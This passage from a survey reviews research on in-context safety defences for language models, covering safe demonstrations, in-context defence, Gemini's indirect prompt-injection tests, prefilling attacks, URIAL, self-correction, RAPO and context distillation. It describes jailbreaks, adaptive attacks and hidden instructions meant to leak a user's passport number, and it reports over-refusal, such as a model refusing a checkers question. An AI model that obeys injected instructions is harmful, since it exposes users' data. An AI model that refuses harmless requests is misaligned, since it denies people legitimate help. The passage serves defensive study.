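Demonstrations can also improve a model's behaviour. If several bad replies in the prompt make the next reply worse, several good ones should make it better, and developers can add them because they control part of almost every prompt their models receive. When developers discover a new kind of unsafe reply after release, they would normally have to collect data and retrain the model. Adding a few examples of better replies to the prompt is quicker because it requires no training.

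### Safe replies to similar conversations

Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, carried out what they believe was the first large-scale test of this idea. They wanted to stop chatbots from making offensive remarks or agreeing with other people's. Their system searches a pool of about 42,000 short exchanges, in which one person says something offensive and the other answers constructively, for ones similar to the current conversation. It puts up to ten of these exchanges in the prompt before the current conversation, and the model writes the next turn. For example, if a user makes a sexist remark, the prompt includes examples of people responding well to sexist remarks.

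The researchers tested three families of models (mainly OPT, but also LLaMA and Vicuna) and compared three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by words shared with the current conversation, and by similarity of meaning. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. On new conversations from the same dataset as the examples, replies became safer as the number of examples increased, at every model size, and both similarity methods led to safer replies than random choice.

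A harder test used DiaSafety, a separate collection of remarks designed to provoke unsafe replies. Ten examples chosen by meaning raised the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model's share of safe replies from 57.8% to 77.6%. Choosing examples by shared words had no clear advantage over random choice on this test, perhaps because each conversation was a single remark, which gave the search few words to match. Random examples still reduced toxicity substantially, so some of the benefit comes from showing the model a considerate tone, whatever the subject.

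A chatbot could score well on safety by apologising constantly, so Meade and colleagues also asked people to compare replies from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with and without ten examples. Three raters judged 150 conversations from each collection. The table shows how often they preferred each version, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Quality | Same collection as the pool: with examples | Without | DiaSafety: with examples | Without |
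|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 71.1% | 8.7% | 56.7% | 14.4% |
| Engaging | 35.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 26.7% |
| Coherent | 54.0% | 14.2% | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Meade and colleagues conclude that making replies safer did not make them less engaging or coherent. This is true on DiaSafety, but on the other collection raters found the original model more engaging.

They also compared the method with fine-tuning on safe replies and with Director, which trains a model to avoid toxic words as it writes. These results are for the 6.7-billion-parameter model on DiaSafety:

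| Method | Safe according to the classifier | Safe according to PerspectiveAPI | Relevant to the conversation | Win rate with GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Ten examples | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| Director | 79.8% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

Whether examples or fine-tuning worked better depends on the measure of safety. PerspectiveAPI, an automatic toxicity scorer, scores each reply without its conversation, and Meade and colleagues suspect that it wrongly flags replies that discuss an offensive remark to reject it. Examples produced clearly more relevant replies than either kind of training. GPT-3.5's preference for replies produced with examples is weaker evidence, because examples also tended to make replies longer (by 38% in the 30-billion-parameter model on the other collection),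 and a model used as a judge may favour longer answers.

Most of these models had no safety training, so the examples partly substituted for post-training (discussed in the next section). But Vicuna also became less toxic, even though its developers had already trained it as an assistant. The tests covered conversations of at most two turns, and nobody in them tried to counteract the examples.

### In-context defence

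Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used a simpler version of the method against deliberate attacks and called it in-context defence. It has four steps:

1. Collect a few harmful requests.
2. Put each request to a safety-trained model without any attack, and keep its refusal.
3. Place these pairs of requests and refusals before the user's message.
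4. Give the whole prompt to the model and return its reply to the user.

The same one or two pairs serve for every user, so the method needs no search and no access to the model's weights.

Wei and colleagues explain why so few examples might suffice by treating the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

> P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and P_H and P_S are the probabilities of that text under a harmful source and a safe one. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful source before any demonstrations. Safety training is meant to make λ small. This setup is close to the Bayesian account of harmful demonstrations in an earlier section, with λ as the prior for harmful behaviour.

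The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Both sources are equally likely to produce any given request, so only the replies distinguish them.
- Each source answers a request in the same way whatever came before it.
- The safe source's most likely reply to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under the safe source as under the harmful one, and the reverse holds for the harmful source's most likely reply. A larger Δ means that the sources are easier to tell apart.

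Let k be the number of safe demonstrations and ε the extra harm that the developer will tolerate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected harmfulness of the model's reply is then at most ε above that of the safe source if:

> k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

The proof tracks the ratio P_H/P_S, which compares how well the two sources explain the prompt. Each safe demonstration divides this ratio by at least e^Δ, so after k demonstrations it is at most e^(−kΔ). Wei and colleagues show that the extra harmfulness is at most 2/(1 − λ) times the ratio. Requiring that product to be at most ε and solving for k gives the bound.

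Suppose the harmful source has a weight of 0.05, the developer will tolerate extra harm of 0.01, and Δ is 1. The three logarithms are 0.69, 0.05 and 4.61, which add up to 5.35, so six demonstrations are enough. If Δ were 0.1, the bound would be 54 demonstrations.

The corresponding bound for an attacker who uses harmful demonstrations has ln(1/λ) in place of ln(1/(1 − λ)). With the same numbers, it is 8.29, or nine demonstrations. The attacker needs more demonstrations than a defender because the model starts out mostly safe, and the difference grows as safety training makes λ smaller. Wei and colleagues see this as consistent with their experiments, in which one or two safe examples had a clear effect but attacks often needed ten or more harmful ones.

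However, the theorem only gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough. If we apply Bayes' theorem directly under the same assumptions, the odds of the harmful source start at 1 to 19, and each safe example divides them by about 2.7. After two examples they are about 1 to 140, which meets the target of 0.01. By the same calculation, the attacker needs eight examples. Two and eight match the experiments better than six and nine do, although the values of λ and Δ are invented.

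The least realistic assumption is that each source is unaffected by its context. This lets the proof multiply the effects of the demonstrations together, and it means the context can only change the balance between two fixed ways of replying. Real replies depend on context in other ways, as the earlier experiments with relevant documents and reordered demonstrations showed.

The assumption also does not account for the attack. In the worked example, a plain harmful request carries at most 0.05 of extra risk before the developer adds any examples, so the theorem describes a small improvement to a model that is already fairly safe. A jailbreak may present a request so that even a cautious reader sees nothing wrong with it, and staying close to the safe source gives little protection if that source would also comply. The theorem explains how a few examples could have a large effect, but it does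 not guarantee that they will stop any particular attack.

### Measured protection in chat models

Wei and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna, Llama-2, Qwen and GPT-4 with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The table gives attack success rates without the defence and with two safe examples.

| Kind of attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string, transferred from other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
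| Request rewritten repeatedly by another model | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| Optimised string, adapted to the defence | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | Not tested |
| Optimised wording, adapted to the defence | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | Not tested |

A single safe example reduced an attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 21% to 0%, an often-quoted result that is among the best of these. A written reminder to be safe reduced the rate only to 14%. But the researchers had optimised that attack on other models, without taking the safe examples into account. When they optimised the same kind of attack against Llama-2 with the examples in place, it still succeeded 20% of the time. Across the three open models, two examples reduced the adapted attack's average success rate from 65% to 40%, which is a real reduction but hardly enough for a developer to rely on alone.

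Safe examples can also compete directly with harmful ones. Wei and colleagues put one or two safe examples at the start of Vicuna's prompt and followed them with harmful demonstrations:

| Safe examples | One harmful example | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two safe examples nearly cancelled the effect of one harmful example, but against ten harmful examples the attack success rate stayed above 50%. The second safe example added very little to the effect of the first. An attacker with a long context window can supply far more than ten harmful examples, and the developer pays to process the safe examples on every request.

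The defence had little effect on ordinary performance. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's average score went from 70.3 to 69.8 with two examples, and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Vicuna's score went from 6.68 to 6.59 out of 10, and GPT-4's from 8.89 to 9.24. Replies took at most 2% longer. Wei and colleagues call the method harmless based on these results, but neither test focuses on innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Examples of refusal seem most likely to make a model wrongly refuse requests of this kind.

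The requests in the safe examples came from AdvBench, the same collection as the test requests. Meade and colleagues had found that similar examples help more than random ones, so the defence might work less well on requests unlike those in the examples.

### Instructions hidden in emails

Protecting a model with safe examples is harder when the attacker is not the user. An assistant that summarises a person's email must read messages from strangers, and one of them may contain instructions addressed to the assistant. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its own models against this threat. In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and hidden instructions in the email tell Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if the model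 issues the command to send the number.

The defence combined a short explanation of such attacks with worked examples. Some examples showed a model obeying the hidden instructions, and others showed a model ignoring them and doing what the user had asked. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the defence reduced the success rate of one attack from 98.2% to 14.9%. The success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 99.4% and 87.8% to 8.8% each. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, success rates fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to learn from examples. If so, stronger in-context learning helps the defender here.

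They used the Flash model to find out which features of the defence mattered:

| Material added to the prompt | Position | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.4% |
| Explanation only | System instructions | 98.2% |
| Explanation, one example of obeying and one of ignoring | System instructions | 89.6% |
| Explanation and four examples of obeying | System instructions | 95.8% |
| Explanation, four examples of obeying and four of ignoring | System instructions | 91.6% |
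| Explanation only | After the email | 63.4% |
| Explanation and one example of ignoring | After the email | 19.8% |

Position in the prompt had the largest effect. The explanation did not help when it was among the system instructions at the start of the prompt, but placing it after the email cut attack success by 35 points. Adding one example of the right behaviour there reduced attack success to about 20%. This agrees with the earlier finding that later demonstrations have more influence on whether a model complies with harmful requests.

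Shi and colleagues report no strong relationship between the number of examples and attack success. Eight examples did slightly worse than two, although with 500 test prompts the difference could be chance. The paper does not identify a cause, but the content of the examples may partly explain the result. Four examples of a model obeying the attacker, with none of it resisting, demonstrate mostly the wrong behaviour, and the model has to rely on the explanation to avoid copying it. The single example that worked well showed only the right behaviour, but it also came after the email, so the experiment does not separate the effect of content from that of position.

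The defence worked best after the email, but there it also made summaries of harmless emails worse. Their automatic quality score fell from 0.29 to as low as 0.12, a drop that would make the defence of little use in a summarisation product. With the defence in the system instructions, the score barely changed, from 0.287 to 0.283.

The examples also take up space in the prompt. Shi and colleagues estimate that the defence adds about 100 tokens for the explanation and up to 200 for each example, so it adds up to about 500 tokens to every request with two examples and 1,700 with eight. They expect the delay to be negligible as long as the prompt fits in the model's context window.

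### Attackers who know about the examples

For the Gemini 1.5 tests, the researchers developed their attacks against an undefended model, but a real attacker may discover the defence and work around it. For Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues therefore tested two versions of each attack, one developed against the undefended model and one against the defended model. The attacks hid instructions in a shared calendar event. The table compares the examples of safe replies with a warning, placed after the event, that tells the model not to reveal private information.

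| Kind of attack | No defence | Examples, attack not adapted | Examples, attack adapted | Warning, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model proposes wording and a score guides the changes | 96.8% | 46.2% | 59.8% | 8.4% |
| Search over strings of tokens | 98.6% | 34.4% | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Tree search over natural wording | 100.0% | 67.6% | 98.4% | 10.8% |

The examples gave almost no protection against the strongest adapted attack. Finding that attack took 1,620 queries to the model, and creating an effective attack on the undefended version had cost less than $10. The examples therefore did not make an attack prohibitively expensive, at least for anyone who could query the defended model.

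The warning was far more effective, although it contained no examples. Shi and colleagues think the main difference was that the examples came before the event and the warning came after it. The content also differed. A warning never to reveal private information blocks this attack, but it would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. They suspect the warning is overfitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one command.

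Google then trained the resistance into the model's weights. The team gave a model the warning, kept the replies in which it ignored the hidden instructions, and trained Gemini 2.5 on them, alongside reinforcement learning. Attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 then succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, down from 92%. But a newly adapted tree search still succeeded in 94.6% of attempts in the calendar test. Adding the warning to the trained model reduced this to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning alone on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning.

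These tests measured the models alone. Google's products add other safeguards, such as filters, so the figures are not the success rates an attacker would achieve against a real user.

### Putting the example last

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one fixed example, a harmful request with a clear refusal, after the user's request instead of before it. The defence relies on this position, which puts the refusal after any harmful demonstrations an attacker has added to the context. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models against four kinds of attack that build up a misleading context, with the in-context defence of Wei and colleagues as one baseline. They report that the example substantially reduced attack success while preserving general performance and performance on long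 documents.

To explain this, they propose that each harmful demonstration moves the model's internal representation of the request a little further from the region that triggers a refusal, and that one refusal is enough to move it back. They argue that safety training maps many kinds of harmful requests to a few kinds of refusals, which would give a single refusal an unusually strong effect. They did observe the drift away from refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 1 to 16.

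The second half of the explanation cannot be right as stated. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can affect the reply but not how the model has already represented the request. A simpler explanation is that the model gives more weight to recent text, as in the Gemini experiment. If the defence depends on recency, an attacker who can influence text after the example could defeat it.

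If a model reasons before it answers, examples of safe replies could also go in its reasoning, which comes after the user's prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which safety instructions inside the model's reasoning worked better than changes to the user's prompt. They attribute this to such models paying more attention to their own reasoning than to the input. The experiment used instructions, so examples of safe reasoning may not have the same effect.

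### When the attacker starts the reply

Even a well-placed refusal can be the wrong kind of example for defending against a prefilling attack. In this attack, anyone who runs an open model can write the opening words of its reply and let it continue. If those words agree to a harmful request, the model has already passed the point at which it would normally refuse. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tested safe examples against this attack on nine open models from the Llama, Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral families.

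One study compared ordinary refusals with replies that begin by agreeing, then change direction with "however" and refuse. It reports attack success rates averaged over nine models, with another model judging whether each attack had worked. SorryBench covers 45 kinds of unsafe request and is more varied than AdvBench.

| Test collection | No examples | Plain refusals | Agreement followed by refusal |
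|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.0% | 50.4% | 10.7% |
| SorryBench | 57.1% | 52.4% | 39.6% |

Examples of plain refusals made little difference to most models, and raising their number from 2 to 16 had almost no effect. They show a model how to begin a refusal, but the attacker has already written the beginning of the reply. Examples that start to comply and then refuse show the model how to recover. On AdvBench, they reduced the attack success rate for Vicuna-13B from 91.3% to 4.0%. Mistral-7B was an exception, with attacks still succeeding 63.1% of the time.

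The smaller benefit on SorryBench suggests that the examples do not generalise well to unfamiliar requests. Xue and colleagues also conclude that the defence often depends on how closely the examples resemble the user's request. Retrieving similar examples, as Meade and colleagues did, might help, but an attacker can choose requests unlike any example in the pool.

Combining attacks also weakened the defence. When Xue and colleagues added role-play or rules against refusing to the prompt, the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B with the better examples rose from 10% to 72–78%. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0% to 30–59%. In most of these tests the examples that change course still did better than plain refusals, but neither kind of example came close to stopping the combined attacks.

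Whoever runs an open model controls its entire prompt and can delete the safe examples. The defence therefore makes more sense for a hosted service that lets customers supply the start of a reply but adds its own material to the prompt.

### Over-refusal

Xue and colleagues found that the examples that best protected against the attack also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests. This over-refusal is the "no free lunch" in the title, and larger models were no less prone to it. They blame the pre-training data, which they think contains too few sentences that begin by agreeing and then turn to a refusal.

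The choice of examples may be a more direct cause of refusals of harmless requests. Every example in this defence ends in a refusal, so the examples fit the rule "refuse everything" as well as they fit "refuse harmful requests". Suppose a model with little safety training gives a weight of 90% to "answer everything", 9% to "refuse harmful requests" and 1% to "refuse everything". Enough refusals of harmful requests will eliminate "answer everything", but they don't help the model choose between the other two rules, whose weights become 90% and 10%. The model now resists harmful requests, but it also refuses one harmless request in ten instead of one in a hundred.

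The two-source theorem of Wei and colleagues does not account for over-refusal. Because its safe source does not depend on the context, examples of refusal cannot make that source more likely to refuse a harmless question. If the safe source answers such questions normally, the theorem predicts no over-refusal.

If this explanation is correct, the remedy is to include harmless requests with helpful answers among the examples. A single helpful answer is very unlikely under a "refuse everything" rule, so one or two would greatly reduce that rule's weight. The examples for a pharmacy's chatbot, for instance, could show it refusing to help poison someone and explaining the safe dose of a painkiller. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues included such pairs in their defences.

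In the earlier experiments on mixed demonstrations, adding ordinary helpful exchanges made some models more resistant to harmful requests and others less resistant, so a developer would have to test the mixture on each model. The safe replies do not have to be refusals. Meade and colleagues retrieved replies that engaged with what the other person had said, and their model remained at least as coherent and relevant in ordinary conversation as it had been without them.

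## Aligning a model through its context alone

Most of the safeguards in the previous section add examples to a model that has already had some post-training. In-context alignment is more ambitious because it tries to make a base model behave like a good assistant using only the prompt. If that worked well, it would suggest that base models already contain most of what alignment requires.

### Three examples for a base model

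A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or by inventing further questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, proposed a remedy called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. They contain a general instruction to be helpful, polite, honest and harmless, followed by three worked examples:

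- a question about types of renewable energy
- a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights
- a user who wants to hurt a friend for stealing money, with a reply that comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options

Lin and colleagues wrote the replies in the style of a commercial assistant. A typical reply opens by engaging with the question, gives details in a numbered list and ends with a friendly summary.

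The test of URIAL used 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 graded the replies to the ordinary requests on five qualities, such as clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the replies to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with the safety score in brackets.

| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Developer's or third party's tuned version |
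|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher overall than their tuned versions. The style of the examples seems to matter, because Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written ones, although URIAL also added the general instruction, which may explain some of the difference. Five more examples raised that model's safety score to 4.97 but slightly lowered its other scores. Lin and colleagues still expect models to need tuning for coding, mathematics and use as agents.

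### Whether post-training changes only style

The idea for URIAL came from a comparison of base and tuned models. Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and recorded where it ranked the tuned model's choice.

For Llama-2-7B, the base and tuned models agreed on the most probable token at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", or parts of safety disclaimers. The models also differed less as the reply went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pre-training. Their findings support the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which another group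 had proposed after successfully fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples.

The percentages make post-training look less important for safety than it is. In a 300-token reply, the remaining 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single token near the start can determine whether the model refuses. The base model is also given everything the tuned model has already written. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any language model can predict "cannot". The comparison therefore shows that a base model can continue a refusal, but not that it would have started one.

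### Later tests of URIAL

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared URIAL with the official tuned versions of nine base models on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored from 1 to 10. The table gives five of the nine results.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | Tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Tuned |
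|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. URIAL scored higher only on the first answer, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested. From the earlier Mistral version to the later one, the tuned model's score on the first answer rose by 0.75, while URIAL's fell by 0.50. URIAL's early wins may therefore be partly due to weak post-training in the models it beat.

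Part of URIAL's success also came from settings outside the prompt. Lin and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable token and penalised repetition. Under these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the examples to see which parts mattered. When they removed the questions and kept only the answers, Mistral's first score hardly changed (6.94 instead of 6.99). When they paired each question with an answer from an unrelated category, the score fell to 4.13, well below what the model achieved without examples. These results fit the view that a base model mostly uses the examples to learn what a good reply looks like.

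Adding examples to the prompt stopped improving first-answer scores after roughly 10 to 30 examples, when they were still below those of the tuned models. With the same small set of examples, prompting and fine-tuning scored similarly on first answers with Mistral, and prompting did better on Llama-3.1-8B with 3 to 30 examples. But fine-tuning continued to improve with more data, and it improved second answers even though the training examples contained no follow-ups. Adding more single-exchange examples to the prompt made second answers worse.

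MT-Bench measures helpfulness, so these results don't show whether a prompt can make a base model safe. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested both helpfulness and safety in *RIDE*. They reran URIAL on three base models, using most of the original requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-2-7B averaged 4.15 and Mistral-7B averaged 4.50, both a little below their original scores. OLMo-7B averaged 3.51, and its safety score was only 2.70, so the same prompt does not make every base model safe.

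Each example's contribution was measured by how much adding it changed a model's scores. Rewriting 20 helpful examples to be longer, friendlier and better structured increased their average benefit from 0.18 to 1.02 points, but their safety benefit rose only from 0.08 to 0.14. Examples that refuse a harmful request and then offer useful guidance raised safety by 2.19 points. The table shows the effect of replacing one of three helpful examples with such a refusal.

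| Base model | Safety: three helpful examples | Safety: two helpful, one refusal | Overall: two helpful, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.81 | 4.45 | 4.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.13 | 4.89 | 4.60 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.79 | 2.69 | 3.48 |

Examples written in a polished, helpful manner were therefore not enough to make these models refuse harmful requests. The prompt also had to include an example of a refusal, which made the replies somewhat less deep and engaging. The overall scores are close to URIAL's, and they may overstate the benefit of the new examples because GPT-4o both rewrote the examples and graded the replies.

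### Critiques as examples

A developer has to write URIAL's examples in advance, but a model can also create useful context by answering a request, criticising the answer and trying again. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats each attempt as an example with three parts: the request, the reply and a critique or score. Because the critique shows which replies are bad, the model can learn from them as well as from good ones. Preference optimisation uses data in much the same form, but changes the model's weights.

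Their theory covers a simple numerical task in which the model never sees the correct answer, only earlier attempts and their scores. Suppose attempt y₁ scored higher than attempt y₂. One step of gradient descent on a standard loss for learning from preferences, the Bradley–Terry loss, changes the model's prediction ŷ as follows (simplified here from their version):

> ŷ ← ŷ + 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂)

The prediction moves in the direction from the worse attempt to the better one. η is the step size, and β₂ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the current prediction gets closer to the worse attempt. For example, if the prediction and the worse attempt are both 0, the better attempt is 1 and η is 0.25, then β₂ is 0.73 and the prediction moves to 0.37. If the critic ranks the two attempts in the wrong order, the prediction moves to −0.13, away from the better attempt.

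Wang and colleagues proved that one attention layer with two heads can carry out this step, and that N − 1 stacked transformer blocks can do the same for N attempts. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that language models learn them. In small transformers trained on the artificial task, predictions became much worse when the researchers replaced some of the scores with random numbers, as expected from the theory.

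They also tried a simple version on chat models, in which the model answers, checks its answer for harm or bias, and answers again. This reduced social bias in most of the categories they tested, and categories with more accurate checks tended to improve more. Against attacks on Vicuna-7B, the success rates were:

| Kind of attack | No defence | In-context defence | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
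| String optimised for each request | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Transferred string | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Optimised wording | 91% | 86% | 29% |

The self-check did better than fixed examples of refusal in every row of the table. However, the attacks were apparently not adapted to either defence, and the self-check might do much worse against attacks that were, as in-context defence did.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment in which a model revised essays and increasingly overrated them. The difference may be that harm is easier to recognise than bad writing. The models' checks for harmful replies were nearly always right. On the bias test, Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the critiques. Correct critiques helped for up to three rounds, but the model's own critiques began to make answers worse after about one round. A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve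 even with correct critiques.

### How much safe reasoning a request needs

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can judge whether a request is safe before drafting a reply. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each safety judgement in the reasoning as an example that helps the model judge the original request. They ask how many such judgements a disguised request requires.

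In their model, an attack combines one harmful goal, c₀, with k harmless elements, such as a role-play setting:

> x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

The elements are orthogonal unit vectors. The model's harm detector, w, gives the harmful goal a score of δ and each harmless element a score of 0. A plain harmful request therefore scores δ, which Wei and colleagues use as the threshold for refusal. The disguised request scores δ/(k + 1), so the model complies.

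Each step of safe reasoning identifies the harmful goal and labels it as something to refuse. Using an earlier result that attention can imitate gradient descent, Wei and colleagues calculate that t such steps change the detector to w + ηt(1 − δ)c₀. The disguised request now scores:

> [δ + ηt(1 − δ)] / (k + 1)

This reaches the threshold when:

> t ≥ kδ / [η(1 − δ)]

The amount of safe reasoning must therefore grow in proportion to the number of harmless elements. With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, refusing an attack with four harmless elements takes 10 steps, and refusing one with eight takes 20.

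The result depends heavily on how the model judges the request. In the proof, the model always scores the whole mixture, even when its reasoning has clearly identified the harmful goal. If it restated the goal without the disguise and judged only that, the score would be δ and it would refuse at once for any k. The formula also implies that a model with a more sensitive harm detector needs more reasoning, partly because δ sets both the threshold and the starting score. The theorem is better read as an account of how irrelevant material can hide a harmful goal than as a minimum length for safe reasoning.

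Wei and colleagues also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning was safe reasoning. On the simplest of three attack levels, the share was 55.1% when the model refused and 27.2% when the attack succeeded. On the hardest level, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%, and attacks succeeded 58% of the time, up from 9% on the simplest. But they counted any sentence containing terms such as "harm", "illegal" or "cannot" as safe reasoning. A model that is already going to refuse will naturally use these words, so the correlation doesn't show that more safe reasoning causes refusals.

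The training method, RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization), is a better test of cause. It has two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis. The analysis is two or three sentences long for a direct request and at least eight for a complex one.
2. Reinforcement learning gives each attempt two scores. One is +1 if the safety analysis suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it is not a safety analysis at all. The other is +1 or −1, depending on whether the model refused a harmful request or helped with a harmless one.

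With suitable instructions, the original model acts as the judge. The table shows results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Best rival method | XSTest requests answered | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 16.9% | 99.2% → 90.4% | 63.0% → 60.3% |
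| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 20.7% | 97.6% → 91.2% | 41.9% → 41.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.7% → 5.6% | 18.2% | 96.0% → 93.6% | 31.2% → 30.3% |

The protection is substantial, although over-refusal increased in all three models. The training attacks came from the same project as WildJailbreak, which probably helped, but attack success also fell to between 2.7% and 5.7% on a separate collection. Attackers who used another model to refine their prompts succeeded between 14% and 19% of the time against the two smaller models.

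The safety analysis accounts for only some of the improvement. On Qwen3-1.7B, after the same fine-tuning, rewarding only the final answer reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 22.3%. Rewarding a suitable safety analysis as well reduced it to 15.8%. Rewarding the analysis alone left it at 34.4%, barely better than fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

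RAPO is not alignment through context alone, because it changes the weights so that the model writes better context for itself. Its first stage is a form of context distillation. Wei and colleagues used a detailed prompt to make the model write safety analyses, then trained the model to produce them without the prompt. In general, context distillation trains a new model to behave without a prompt C as the old model behaves with it:

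> minimise the average over x of KL( p_old(· | C, x) ‖ p_new(· | x) )

Here x is a request, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions over replies. A simpler way to do much the same thing is to generate replies with the prompt, delete the prompt, and fine-tune the model on the remaining text.

The most obvious benefit of context distillation is a shorter prompt. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used it with a prompt of 14 examples, about 7,000 tokens long, according to Lin and colleagues. A company that included that prompt in a million requests a day would process about 7 billion extra tokens, although it could reduce the cost by storing the model's calculations for the fixed text. Distillation also protects against anyone who can delete or rewrite the prompt but can't change the weights.

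In exchange, the developer loses some control. A rule in a prompt can be changed in a moment, and anyone can read the new version. Changing a distilled rule requires more training, then tests to find out what the model learned. The new model also copies the old one's mistakes, and it may not behave as if the prompt were present on requests unlike those in the training data. Similarly, the Gemini 2.5 training described in the previous section gave little protection against a newly adapted attack.

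### Letting the model consult the rules

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) argues that distilling safety rules teaches a model to associate them with refusal. In one example, a user asked how to beat his wife at checkers, and a model trained on distilled reasoning about safety rules connected the request with harassment and refused.

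Their alternative, Adaptive Safe Context Learning, keeps 107 rules in 21 categories outside the model. For each request, the model decides whether to look up rules with a software tool, then reasons about whether the rules it finds apply. In the checkers case, it looked up the relevant policies, concluded that the user wanted advice on strategy, and gave it.

Training again has two stages. The model first imitates about 3,500 examples from a larger model, including some in which the larger model answers a sensitive but harmless request without consulting the rules. The model isn't trained on the text of the retrieved rules, so it learns to use them but not recite them. Reinforcement learning then gives 1.5 points for a safe reply to a harmful request. For a sensitive but harmless request, it gives 0.5 for a safe reply and another 1.0 for helping. The reward drops to zero if the model invents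 rules, and the model loses points for using the tool incorrectly.

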